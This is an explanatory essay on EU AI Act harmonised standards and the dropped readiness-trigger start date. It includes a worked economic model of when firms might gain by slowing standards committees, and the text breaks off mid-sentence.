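# Do readiness-triggered start dates give industry reasons to slow AI safety standards?

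## What are harmonised standards, readiness triggers and longstop dates?

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has requested and then cited in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Firms do not have to follow the standard, but if they do, authorities must presume that their products meet the legal requirements it covers. Because these standards matter so much for compliance, lawmakers sometimes delay a law's duties until the standards are ready. A readiness trigger is a clause that starts the duties a set time after officials judge the standards, guidance or tools ready. A longstop date is the latest date on which the duties can start, even if officials have not judged anything ready.

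The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, to combine a readiness trigger with longstop dates for the Act's high-risk duties. In 2026 the EU's lawmakers, Parliament and the Council, chose fixed dates instead.

### How law and standards divide the work

In EU product law, legislators write the "essential requirements", which protect things like health, safety and the environment, and standards bodies supply the technical detail. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, calls this split the New Approach in its guide *European standards*. Since 2008 legislators have had a set of template provisions called the New Legislative Framework. As Ashton explains in *European product act* (2026), the template keeps product laws consistent, including on conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the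 requirements. The manufacturer or an outside body does this check. The AI Act uses the same framework.

The Act's requirements are broad on purpose. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) cites two examples: people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and the data behind it must have "appropriate statistical properties". An engineer can't test a system against either phrase until someone decides which statistics to measure, on which groups of people, and what result is good enough. In the EU, a standards committee usually makes those decisions.

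### One standard, from request to citation

The first AI Act standard to come out, drafted as prEN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems in line with the law. *Standard setting*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, divides the standard's route into six steps: request, drafting, enquiry, formal vote, publication, and assessment and citation by the Commission.

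The Commission sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. It asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies, to deliver by April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards lists the request's ten subjects, which include risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Standards bodies can refuse a request. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the Standardisation Regulation, gives them one month to answer, and since a 2022 amendment only delegates of the national standards bodies may decide the answer.

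JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts join through their national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend meetings but don't write the text. In a standard, "shall" creates a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. The drafters also attach an annex that maps the standard's requirements to the legal provisions they support. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission review that mapping, Bisconti and Galisai explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026). A vague mapping, they add, weakens the presumption of conformity and raises the risk of litigation.

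Under CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* guidance, a draft leaves its working group once the convenor, with the group's agreement, finds consensus among the participants. It then goes to public enquiry, in which the national bodies collect comments and vote. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the enquiry on the quality management draft ended in January 2026. The other main drafts had not yet entered this stage.

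After the enquiry, the committee works through the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text. Under CEN's *Formal Vote* procedure, the text counts as ratified one month after CEN circulates a positive result. CENELEC rules let the committee decide by simple majority to skip the formal vote if the draft won enough support at enquiry and the committee accepted no technical changes. The quality management standard appeared in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, about three years and five months after the request.

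Publication by the standards bodies has no legal effect of its own. The Commission must first assess whether the standard satisfies the requirements it is meant to cover. If it does, the European Union's Standardisation Regulation obliges the Commission to publish a reference to it in the Official Journal "without delay". The presumption of conformity arises only once that reference is published. According to the European Commission, an authority that doubts a product built to the standard then has the burden of disproving its conformity. The firm must still comply with the law, and the presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers.

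The term "harmonised standard" is used inconsistently, which can mislead. The Standardisation Regulation applies it to any European standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request for this kind of law, whether or not the standard has been cited. An announcement that a harmonised standard is out may therefore concern a document that does not yet give anyone a presumption of conformity.

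### What a firm does without one

Compliance with a harmonised standard is voluntary. Firms can choose what the European Commission's *Harmonised standards* page calls "another technical solution", as long as they meet the legal requirements. The lack of a standard therefore doesn't suspend the law. Once the duties apply, a firm with no standard to follow must work out what a phrase like "appropriate statistical properties" means for its product, run tests it can defend, and record why they are sufficient.

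Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, suggests that a firm without a harmonised standard can cite international standards, sector frameworks or emerging good practice as supporting evidence. None of these brings a presumption of conformity, so the firm has to document its reasoning more rigorously. Bisconti and Galisai describe a market in which every provider invents its own proof of adequacy and assessors have to judge evidence that is hard to compare between firms. This is expensive and leaves firms unsure whether an authority will accept their case, so they can sincerely want a standard even though no law requires them to use one.

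### Which AI systems are high-risk

High-risk AI systems are the most strictly regulated systems that the AI Act permits. A system can be classified as high-risk in two ways.

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). One example is software that screens CVs and ranks candidates. Annex III covers such software because of how it is used, whether or not it is part of a physical product.

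Annex I lists existing product laws, such as the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must ordinarily check that product. One example is an AI component that detects and lowers dangerous air pressure in a hospital ventilator.

Harmonised standards are legally voluntary, but a missing standard can prevent some Annex I manufacturers from assessing their own products. Some of the product laws listed in that annex allow self-assessment only if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final form of the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, lets a manufacturer whose product is a high-risk AI system use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements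 for such systems. If neither exists, the manufacturer must use an outside assessor.

### Common specifications

Common specifications are technical requirements that the European Commission may adopt itself when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission's *Article 41* page lists the conditions for AI. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, or produced a text that departs from the request or doesn't adequately address fundamental rights. Even then, the Commission may act only if the Official Journal cites no standard on the subject and is unlikely to cite one within a reasonable period.

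The condition about fundamental rights addresses a difficulty that Pouget and Zuhdi found at CEN and CENELEC, where standard setters were reluctant to fix acceptable levels of risk to such rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority. The Commission's common specifications can be very exact. An earlier one, for medical tests that diagnose conditions like HIV, covers how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, and what thresholds it must pass.

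A system that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. But a firm that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal its common specifications for them.

Ashton reports that industry groups objected when the Commission sought the power to write its own specifications across a range of other product laws. Under the political deal of June 2026 on those laws, the Commission can act without first asking the standards bodies only "as a measure of last resort", and the power lapses after 48 months. The power matters for start dates because a regulator that can write its own specifications does not, in principle, have to wait for a standards committee.

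### Three kinds of start date

A law enters into force when it becomes part of the law, but its duties bind from its date of application, which can be years later. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply only from 2 August 2026 for those under Annex III and 2 August 2027 for those under Annex I. The European Union's 2026 regulation moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old dates.

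The gap gives everyone time to prepare, and firms need some of that time after the standard is finished. *Making digital regulation work*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that implementing a single standard takes 6 to 12 months. The estimate draws on a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, based on interviews with 23 AI providers. The post also argues for later deadlines, so its estimate may be high. Even so, redesigning and retesting a product takes time, so a readiness trigger normally includes a lead time.

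An invented rule shows how the choice of start date matters. Suppose the EU passes a regulation on household robots, which enters into force on 1 January 2030. Robots must stop safely when a child gets in the way. Everyone expects a standard on safe stopping to be ready on 1 January 2032, and lawmakers want firms to have twelve months with it. They could write the start date in three ways:

- A fixed date. The duties start on 1 January 2033, and no decision about readiness can change that.
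- A readiness trigger. The duties start twelve months after the Commission decides that the standard is ready.
- A readiness trigger with a longstop date. The duties start twelve months after that decision, or on 1 July 2033 if that comes sooner.

If the standard is on time, all three give the same answer, 1 January 2033. They come apart when it is late.

| Kind of start date | Duties start if the standard is a year late | Time firms have with the finished standard | Duties start if the standard never comes |
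|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 1 January 2033 | None | 1 January 2033 |
| Readiness trigger | 1 January 2034 | 12 months | Never |
| Readiness trigger with longstop date | 1 July 2033 | 6 months | 1 July 2033 |

Under the fixed date, robot makers bear the whole burden of the standard being late. The standard arrives on the day the duties begin, so they must have prepared from drafts, built their own compliance case, or kept new robots off the market. They can also ask legislators to change the date, and legislators sometimes agree, as they did with the AI Act.

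The plain readiness trigger guarantees manufacturers their full twelve months, however long the delay. But the delay leaves families with children without the rule's protection for another year, and each further month of delay adds a month to that, with no limit.

The longstop version shares the cost out, and a little notation makes the pattern clear. Call the day of the readiness decision *R*, the lead time *L* and the longstop date *D*. With the trigger alone the duties start on *R* + *L*. With the longstop they start on the earlier of two dates:

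start = min(*R* + *L*, *D*)

Here *L* is twelve months and *D* is 1 July 2033, so the turning point is *D* − *L*, or 1 July 2032. Until then, for the first six months of lateness, the clause works like a plain trigger, and each month of delay postpones the duties by a month. After that, the start date stays at 1 July 2033, and each further month of delay gives manufacturers one month less with the finished standard. If the standard is eighteen months late, they have no time with it before the duties start, just as under a fixed date of 1 July 2033.

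The start date also depends on what counts as "ready" and who decides. Ratification, publication and citation can be months apart, and a clause might accept common specifications or official guidance instead of a standard. In the robot example the Commission decides, so a slow Commission would postpone the duties just as a slow standards committee would.

Under a readiness trigger, a late standard delays the duties that depend on it. The firms that will owe those duties often help write the standard, so they may have a reason to slow the work down, or at least not to hurry it.

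## How would the EU's readiness trigger have worked, and why was it dropped?

The Commission proposed its readiness trigger on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the first high-risk duties were due to start. It had learned from consultations that member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act and the outside bodies that would assess products. Firms were also still waiting for harmonised standards, guidance and compliance tools. The Commission argued that these delays could raise costs for businesses and public authorities and slow innovation, so it proposed tying the start date to the availability of compliance support for firms.

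### The clause

The Commission put the trigger in Article 113, which sets the AI Act's start dates. The trigger covered the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections define the systems, set technical requirements for them, and list the duties of the firms that make them and the organisations that use them. They would start to apply only after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available.

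The duties would then have started six months after the decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. With or without a decision, they would have started no later than the longstop dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

A single Commission decision would have started both periods. If the Commission had adopted it on 1 December 2026, a firm selling software that ranks job candidates (Annex III) would have had to comply from 1 June 2027, and the maker of an AI safety component for a ventilator (Annex I) from 1 December 2027. A decision on 1 September 2027 would not have changed either company's start date, because both periods would have run past the longstop dates. Only a decision before *D* − *L* (in the earlier notation) would have brought the duties forward, and that date was 2 June 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for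 Annex I.

The clause could have postponed the duties by at most sixteen months for Annex III and twelve months for Annex I, compared with the original timetable. A later start would also have let more systems avoid the duties through an exemption for those already on sale when the duties began.

The Commission justified the longer lead time for Annex I by pointing to the original Act, which had also given those systems a later date. But the original gap was a year, and the new clause cut it to six months if the Commission made its decision early, or eight if the longstop dates applied.

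### What counted as support, and who judged it

The clause did not require harmonised standards. The European Commission wrote in recital 22, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, that the support "may include harmonised standards, common specifications, and Commission guidelines", so each of the three could have counted. The word "may" left it unclear whether the Commission needed all of them or only one.

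The proposal also did not define "adequate". The Commission had asked for standards on ten subjects. The clause gave no rule for deciding whether it would be enough, for example, to have standards on seven, only guidelines on two and nothing on one.

The trigger, as the Commission wrote it, would have let the Commission start the duties without waiting for the standards committee. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's note from that December, described the trigger more narrowly, as a decision that adequate harmonised standards were in place. Under that rule, a slow committee could have delayed the duties until the longstop dates.

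The Commission could itself write two of the three kinds of support, common specifications and guidelines. It could adopt common specifications only after the standards bodies had failed in one of the ways listed in Article 41, but guidelines had no such condition. It was already preparing guidelines on how to classify high-risk systems, on the requirements those systems must meet, and on the obligations of the firms that make and use them. So it could, in principle, have published the guidelines, judged them adequate and started the countdown to the rules taking effect before any standard was finished.

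Firms would have gained much less from guidelines than from standards, because guidelines set out how the Commission reads the law but give no presumption of conformity. The Commission probably would not have wanted to rely on guidelines alone either, since the lack of standards was one of its main reasons for the delay. Still, the option of using them would have weakened any firm's control over the date, because a firm that slowed the standards committee could not be sure that it was also delaying the duties.

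The Commission alone would have judged whether the support was adequate. The clause did not provide for a vote by member states or an opinion from the European AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act. It also set no deadline for considering the question and did not require the Commission to explain why it had not yet decided. The Commission could therefore have postponed the duties until the longstop dates by doing nothing. A firm that wanted more time could have lobbied the Commission to find the available support inadequate, as well as slowing the drafting of a standard.

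The Commission had cited countries' lateness in setting up national authorities as a reason for delaying the duties. But the clause didn't make those authorities' readiness a condition for starting, so the duties could have begun in a country that had no authority to enforce them.

The other oddity concerned Article 6(5) of the Act, which requires the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. That article is in the sections the trigger would have postponed. Read literally, the trigger would have delayed the Commission's duty to write the guidelines until the Commission had found the available support adequate, even though the guidelines were an obvious part of that support.

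The Commission did not publish an impact assessment, the study that normally compares the options for a new EU law. It called its amendments technical and wrote that there were no policy options "that could meaningfully be tested and compared". It explained its reasoning and reported stakeholders' views in a staff working document. For the start date, at least, a later fixed date was an obvious option to compare, and both the Council and Parliament had chosen it by the end of March 2026.

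### From the trigger to two dates

Parliament and the Council each settle a position on a Commission proposal and then negotiate a common text. In the Council, where national governments sit, the member state holding the presidency drafts the compromises. The second draft, which went to governments on 18 February 2026, no longer contained the trigger and instead set two fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 13 March.

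In Parliament, the internal market and civil liberties committees handled the proposal jointly, led by Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara. They tabled their report on 19 March. The European Parliament's *Report A10-0073/2026* (2026) made the same change, deleting the Commission decision and the six- and twelve-month periods and keeping the two longstop dates as ordinary start dates. The full Parliament backed its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

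Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its formal position on 16 June and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

Parliament and the Council set the two fixed dates at the Commission's longstops, the latest start dates it had proposed. Under the trigger, a decision in January 2027 would have started the Annex III duties in July 2027. Under the final law, they start in December 2027, however early the standards arrive. Job applicants, patients and others whom the duties protect lost the chance of earlier protection. In return, nobody can move the dates by delaying a standard unless legislators agree to amend the law again.

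Some participants wanted a shorter delay or none. Germany's first choice was a fixed twelve-month extension for both groups, which would have started the Annex III duties four months sooner than the final law does. Austria wanted to keep the original dates and postpone only the penalties. On 5 March, Parliament's culture committee adopted an opinion that called for deleting the whole change to the start dates, with 18 votes in favour, none against and three abstentions.

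| Position | Annex III duties start | Annex I duties start |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act as adopted in 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | 6 months after its decision, or 2 December 2027 if sooner | 12 months after its decision, or 2 August 2028 if sooner |
| Germany's preference | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Austria's preference | 2 August 2026, penalties later | 2 August 2027, penalties later |
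| Parliament's culture committee | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Time was short because the Annex III duties would start under the old text, with most of the support missing, if the amendment had not entered into force by 2 August 2026. In December, William Fry advised clients to keep preparing, since nobody knew when a readiness decision would come or whether the amendment would pass. In February, Finland objected to adding new prohibited practices to the proposal because the extra negotiation could push adoption closer to August. A fixed date was also easier to agree on quickly than a clause that still needed criteria and a procedure.

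### The reasons lawmakers gave

Lawmakers defended the postponement and the fixed dates on different grounds.

EU lawmakers largely adopted the Commission's reasons for the postponement. Recital 40 of the European Union's 2026 regulation cites delays in producing standards, common specifications and guidance, and in setting up national authorities. According to the recital, keeping the original date would have risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs. The two lead committees also called a postponement necessary and described it as a central part of the amendment.

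The European Parliament's committees proposed fixed dates in place of the Commission decision "to ensure legal certainty and predictability", according to the explanatory statement in Parliament's report. They also added a recital asking the Commission to have the support ready in due time to avoid further delays. That wording remained almost unchanged in recital 40.

Several governments also favoured fixed dates. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the views of 21 member states. Ireland considered fixed extensions essential for legal certainty, and Estonia wanted clear, fixed deadlines rather than flexible ones. Denmark welcomed what it called definitive deadlines, and Sweden strongly supported the two dates.

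Germany gave the fullest account. It agreed that support for firms, above all harmonised standards, was essential, and thought the Commission's idea went in the right direction in principle. But it feared that a flexible date would add complexity and prolong uncertainty, and believed that only a fixed extension would let firms prepare properly. If the trigger stayed, Germany wanted the law to specify how to judge whether the support was adequate. It also wanted member states or the AI Board to have a stronger role in that judgement, because national authorities would have to police most of the systems.

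If the trigger had entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the final law did, the Annex III duties could have started on any day from late January to early December 2027. Firms would have had six months' notice of the exact day. The post on the OECD's site discussed earlier put the time to implement one standard at 6 to 12 months. On that estimate, a firm that waited for the Commission's decision before starting work would often have been late.

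A fixed date still leaves some uncertainty, however, because firms don't know how long they will have with the finished standards. Estonia insisted on fixed deadlines but also wanted everyone to have enough time to adapt once the standards and guidelines existed. It suggested that the law require the Commission to provide this support before the new dates.

Austria proposed a different response to late standards. Firms would have owed the duties from the original dates, but authorities could not have fined them at first. This would have spared firms the financial risk of misjudging a requirement for which no standard existed. In the meantime, authorities could have given guidance or asked for corrections. Austria's stated concerns included protecting citizens and consumers and supporting innovation.

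None of these arguments is about incentives on standards committees. Recital 40, the committees' explanatory statement and the governments' comments on the start-date clause contain no suggestion that firms might slow a standard to postpone their duties. Parliament's culture committee gave no justification for its proposal to keep the original dates. Germany's demand for criteria and a bigger role for member states comes closest, since it concerns who controls the date, but Germany was worried about the Commission's control.

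The choice of fixed dates is therefore weak evidence of what lawmakers thought about industry's motives. Legal certainty would have been a reason to drop the trigger even if every expert on the committee had been working as fast as possible. Fixed dates do remove a possible reason for delay, but nothing in these documents indicates that lawmakers chose them for that purpose.

### What consumer groups and industry wanted

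DIGITALEUROPE, which represents digital technology firms across Europe, asked for more time, as did the German industry associations BDI and Bitkom. BEUC, the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, wanted any extension to be unconditional, time-limited and non-renewable. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, argued that voluntary standards are not a precondition for legal duties.

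The final law meets BEUC's first two demands, because the extension is unconditional, with no readiness trigger, and time-limited, with an end date. No legislature can guarantee the third, that the date not move again, because Parliament and the Council can always amend it, as they did in 2026. The request in recital 40 to avoid further delays is not binding.

ANEC was right about the law, since a missing standard does not suspend the Act's requirements. But the Commission's case was mainly about the cost of complying without standards. The disagreement is about how much extra cost is acceptable in return for earlier protection. The Commission estimated savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million, but this doesn't resolve the disagreement because the estimate covers the whole proposal, which changed much else besides the start date.

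Firms that wanted more time had little reason to defend the trigger. It would have started the duties on the longstop date or earlier, while the fixed dates start them on the longstop date. The fixed dates therefore give firms at least as long to work with the standards, whenever those arrive. If industry accepted the fixed dates without complaint, that would be weak evidence about whether firms would have exploited the trigger.

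The two lead members of Parliament received input from both companies and civil-society groups. Their declaration of input in the European Parliament's report lists Microsoft, IBM, Google Ireland and Mistral, along with groups such as Access Now and European Digital Rights, but does not include their arguments.

### What the Commission must now deliver

Under the proposal, firms' duties would not have started until the Commission found the support adequate. The final law starts the duties on fixed dates and gives the Commission deadlines for some of the support.

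By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with the product laws in Section A of Annex I. This is a year before the Annex I duties start, about the same lead time as in the Commission's proposal. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify where those product laws already protect people well enough to limit some of the AI Act's requirements. Guidance on monitoring systems after they go on sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III duties start. If the Commission misses any of these deadlines, the duties still start on schedule, so firms have less time to prepare.

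Lawmakers also dealt with a problem with Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to issue classification guidelines. In its February comments to the Council of the EU, Denmark said the draft seemed to postpone these guidelines along with firms' duties. The Commission had already missed its original deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines. Denmark wanted them at least six months before the duties began. The final law exempts Article 6(5) from the postponement, as Parliament's committees had proposed, but the new start-date clause does not include the six-month gap Denmark wanted.

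For machinery, the start date still depends on the Commission finishing a text. The European Union's 2026 regulation moved machinery into the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements matching those in the AI Act to the EU's separate machinery regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. That deadline binds only the Commission. If the Commission misses it, the amended machinery regulation has no default AI requirements that would take effect instead. Manufacturers who want a delay would have to seek it from the Commission, or from Parliament or the Council, either of which can block the new requirements within two months. Holding up a standards committee would not delay the requirements, because the Commission can adopt them before any standard is ready.

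## When would a firm gain by slowing a standard?

Under a readiness trigger with no longstop date, a standard that arrives *m* months late is worth roughly this much to a firm that will owe the duties:

gain = *C*(1 − e^(−*rm*)) + *cm* + *G*(*m*)

where:

- *C* is the one-off cost of complying, for things like redesign, testing and technical documentation.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, meaning how much less a cost matters to the firm for each month it can put it off.
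- *c* is the monthly cost of staying compliant, such as monitoring the product and keeping records.
- *G*(*m*) is what the firm saves on products that escape the duties for good because of the delay.

### A year's delay in numbers

Suppose a company makes software that ranks job applicants. Complying with the standard will cost it €400,000 up front and €10,000 a month after that, and it discounts future costs at 5% a year. The standard is twelve months late.

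The company still has to spend the €400,000, only a year later. At 5%, it could set aside about €380,500 today and have the full sum by then, so the postponement is worth about €19,500. Running costs work differently, because the company never has to make up the twelve months of monitoring and record-keeping that it skips. That saves it €120,000. The year's delay is therefore worth about €139,500 before counting any exempt products. (Discounting the running costs as well would take about €3,000 off the total.)

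Most of the gain comes from avoiding the running costs. At this discount rate, the one-off cost would have to be about €2.4 million, 240 times the monthly cost, before postponing it was worth as much as avoiding them. A company short of cash might discount at 30% a year, which would make postponing the €400,000 worth about €104,000. But most firms have little reason to stall a rule that requires only a single test or certificate. They have more reason to stall one with continuing duties, and many of the AI Act's high-risk duties are continuing.

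Real compliance costs are uncertain. The industry-backed study described in *Making digital regulation work* estimates them at about €200,000 a year for smaller firms and much more for large ones. For a smaller firm, that is roughly €16,700 a month, somewhat above the invented figure. Delay saves only the costs that the duties add, so a medical-device maker that already runs a quality management system under another law would keep paying for most of that system.

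### Products that escape for good

The last term, *G*, comes from grandfathering. Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Recital 39 of the European Union's 2026 regulation, once a firm has lawfully put one unit on the market, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without new duties or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

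A delay therefore newly exempts only products that first go on sale between the old start date and the new one, since earlier products would have been exempt anyway. Under the EU's original timetable, the maker of a hiring system first sold in March 2027 would have had to meet the duties from the first day of sale. Because of the postponement adopted in 2026, the maker can keep selling that system after the new start date of 2 December 2027 without ever having to meet them, provided the design doesn't change significantly.

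*G* can be much larger than the rest of the formula. Suppose all the invented company's compliance costs relate to one new product, which it launches just after the original start date. With a year's delay, the product reaches the market before the duties start. If the company then sells it unchanged for three more years, it avoids the remaining €380,500 of the one-off cost and €360,000 in running costs. *G* is then about €740,000, more than five times the other two terms combined.

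*G* also grows in jumps. A month's delay could be worth hundreds of thousands of euros to a company whose launch is three weeks behind schedule, while a company with no launch planned would get no gain of this kind.

The exemption has limits:

- The Act's outright bans, in Article 5, apply to old systems as well as new ones.
- A significant design change after the start date brings in all the high-risk duties, including the conformity assessment.
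- Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however long they have been on sale.
- AI components of the EU's large border and security databases follow a separate timetable.

The second limit matters a great deal for software, which firms update constantly. A company that redesigns its product every year gains little from grandfathering, so delay mainly saves it running costs. How much a firm gains from delay therefore depends heavily on which updates authorities count as "significant".

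The rule that one unit is enough also carries some legal uncertainty, because it appears only in a recital, which is not binding. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the industry association, called the legacy clause crucial and asked lawmakers to move the rule into the Act itself, but they left it in the recital.

Critics and business lawyers both expected the exemption to encourage earlier product launches. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and other civil-society groups, warned that the postponement gave providers a "counter-productive incentive" to sell before the new deadline. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quoted Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who thought the incentive would be strongest for the riskiest systems because they carry the most obligations.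 *EU's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes For Cos* (2025), by Van Eecke and Eastwood of the law firm Cooley, told companies that the clause would encourage most businesses to speed up launches. It also noted that the clause departs from the usual approach to physical products such as electronics.

These are all predictions, and none of the three sources includes a count of products that firms rushed out. A fixed date gives firms the same reason to launch early, but under a readiness trigger, a firm running late can try to move the deadline as well as the launch.

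### What delay costs a firm

A late standard also has costs for the firms that will use it, and some of them depend on how lawmakers write the trigger.

If the duties can't start until the standard is ready, firms will always have a standard to follow when the duties apply. But under the Commission's 2025 clause, guidelines alone might have started the duties, and a firm that had delayed the standard would then have had to defend its own tests without a presumption of conformity. DIGITALEUROPE calls standards the preferred compliance route for most companies, particularly small firms and startups with few regulatory staff. Those firms would have the most to lose if the duties started without a standard.

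Some Annex I manufacturers would also lose the option of assessing their own products and have to pay an outside assessor, and they might have to wait for one. DIGITALEUROPE warns that assessment bodies approved under the existing product laws are not automatically equipped, or willing, to take on AI Act work. Few makers of Annex III systems face this risk, because outside assessment of those systems currently concerns only biometric ones, according to recital 43 of the European Union's regulation.

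Any readiness trigger makes planning harder. DIGITALEUROPE found it "conceptually sound" to link the start date to standards but objected that the Commission's clause made key dates depend on a Commission assessment. It said firms typically need at least 12 months after a standard is cited, and asked for December 2027 and August 2028 as default dates. Those were the latest dates on offer, so the request doesn't show how much delay its members would have given up for certainty. Van Eecke and Eastwood advised businesses to plan for the later dates and also model an early start. Maintaining both plans costs money. If the invented company kept two compliance engineers on standby for a year at €6,000 a month each, it would spend €144,000, slightly more than the delay saves it.

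Buyers can also make delay expensive. A hospital or bank may want recognised proof that a system is safe before it signs a contract, whether or not the law requires it. If the company loses one contract worth more than €139,500 in profit because there is no standard, the year's delay costs it more than it saves.

Finally, a firm that has prepared early loses its lead when a standard is delayed. It may have spent its €400,000 expecting that rivals would struggle to comply on time, and each month of delay gives them another month to catch up.

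### Which firms gain and which lose

The same twelve-month delay can therefore benefit one firm a lot and leave another worse off. The table compares different versions of the invented company.

| Invented firm | One-off cost postponed | Running costs avoided | Exempt products | Gain from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | €19,500 | €120,000 | None | €139,500 |
| Short of cash, discounts at 30% | €104,000 | €120,000 | None | €224,000 |
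| Launches during the delay, sells unchanged for three more years | €19,500 | €120,000 | €740,500 | €880,000 |
| Already prepared, keeps its compliance team running | None | None | None | None, and it loses its lead |

These figures leave out standby staff and lost contracts, which could turn any of the gains into a loss.

A firm has the most to gain from slowing a standard if it is unprepared, plans to launch a product soon, and sells to private buyers who don't ask for certificates. But once that product is on the market and exempt, the firm would benefit if the duties started immediately, because competitors launching later would have to bear costs that it avoided. An established firm is in this position from the start if its products are already exempt and it doesn't plan to redesign them.

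The effect of a firm's size is harder to predict. Large firms usually have more products, so a delay would spare them more running costs and might cover more of their launches. But *Making digital regulation work* also reports that large firms absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so a large firm might welcome duties that its smaller competitors can barely afford. Consultants and assessment bodies sell compliance services, so they generally want the duties to start sooner.

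Firms in the same industry can thus want opposite things, so knowing that a firm will owe the duties is not enough to infer its motives. One also needs to know what it plans to launch, how often it redesigns its products, and how much it has already spent.

### Leaving the stalling to others

Even firms that want a delay may do nothing to cause one. If a standard is late, the duties start late for every firm, including those that never attended a meeting, so each firm would rather free-ride, leaving the work of slowing the standard to others.

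In the original case, a month of delay is worth about €11,600 to the company. If stalling cost it €50,000 in staff time, travel and goodwill, its own efforts would have to lengthen the delay by more than four months for it to break even. If a hundred firms were in the same position, a year's delay would be worth almost €14 million to them together, but the firm that did the work would still receive only its own €139,500, and it would gain more if another firm did the work instead.

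*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites a 2002 estimate that a medium-sized or large corporate user of standards spends $50,000 a year on each standards body it joins. A firm that already has a seat for other reasons spends much less to stall a standard, because its expert already attends the meetings and only has to raise more objections.

Free-riding protects the timetable only against active stalling, which firms would rather let others pay for. Firms are also tempted to leave the drafting to others, because writing a standard takes expert labour and the finished text benefits even those that contributed nothing. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011), a survey of the research, points to evidence of such free-riding in the development of an Ethernet networking standard. A readiness trigger makes this worse. A firm that would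 gain from delay can keep its best engineers on its own products, and nobody can prove that it did so to postpone the law. Free-riding does not discourage this kind of delay, because withholding engineers saves the firm money.

A few firms can still actively stall a standard, because standards bodies look for consensus. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines consensus partly as "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned. The people running the process must also try to reconcile conflicting arguments. One or two participants who keep objecting may therefore be enough to slow a text, whereas speeding it up takes cooperation from many. Formal votes can eventually override the objectors, depending on the body's rules.

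It is hard to limit this power without silencing people who have found a real fault. According to an account quoted by Farrell and Simcoe, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no effective strategy for dealing with a person who blocks progress while still giving a fair hearing to one with a genuine reason to reopen a decision. A single firm with a very large *G* could therefore delay a standard, even if most of the industry would rather finish it.

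### What economists know about slow committees

Most economic research on standards committees concerns compatibility standards, which let products from different makers work together. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee, where firms negotiate before committing, with a market, where one firm commits and others may follow. In their model, the committee is slower but more likely to end in a common standard, and it performs better overall even when speed matters.

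They treated the committee as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in. Farrell and Simcoe, whose paper came out in a journal in 2012, developed the idea further. In their model two firms each propose a technology, and each knows the quality of only its own. The contest ends when one concedes. If the adopted technology has quality *q*, its sponsor receives *Wq* and the other firm receives *Lq*, with *W* larger than *L*. They measure each side's vested interest as

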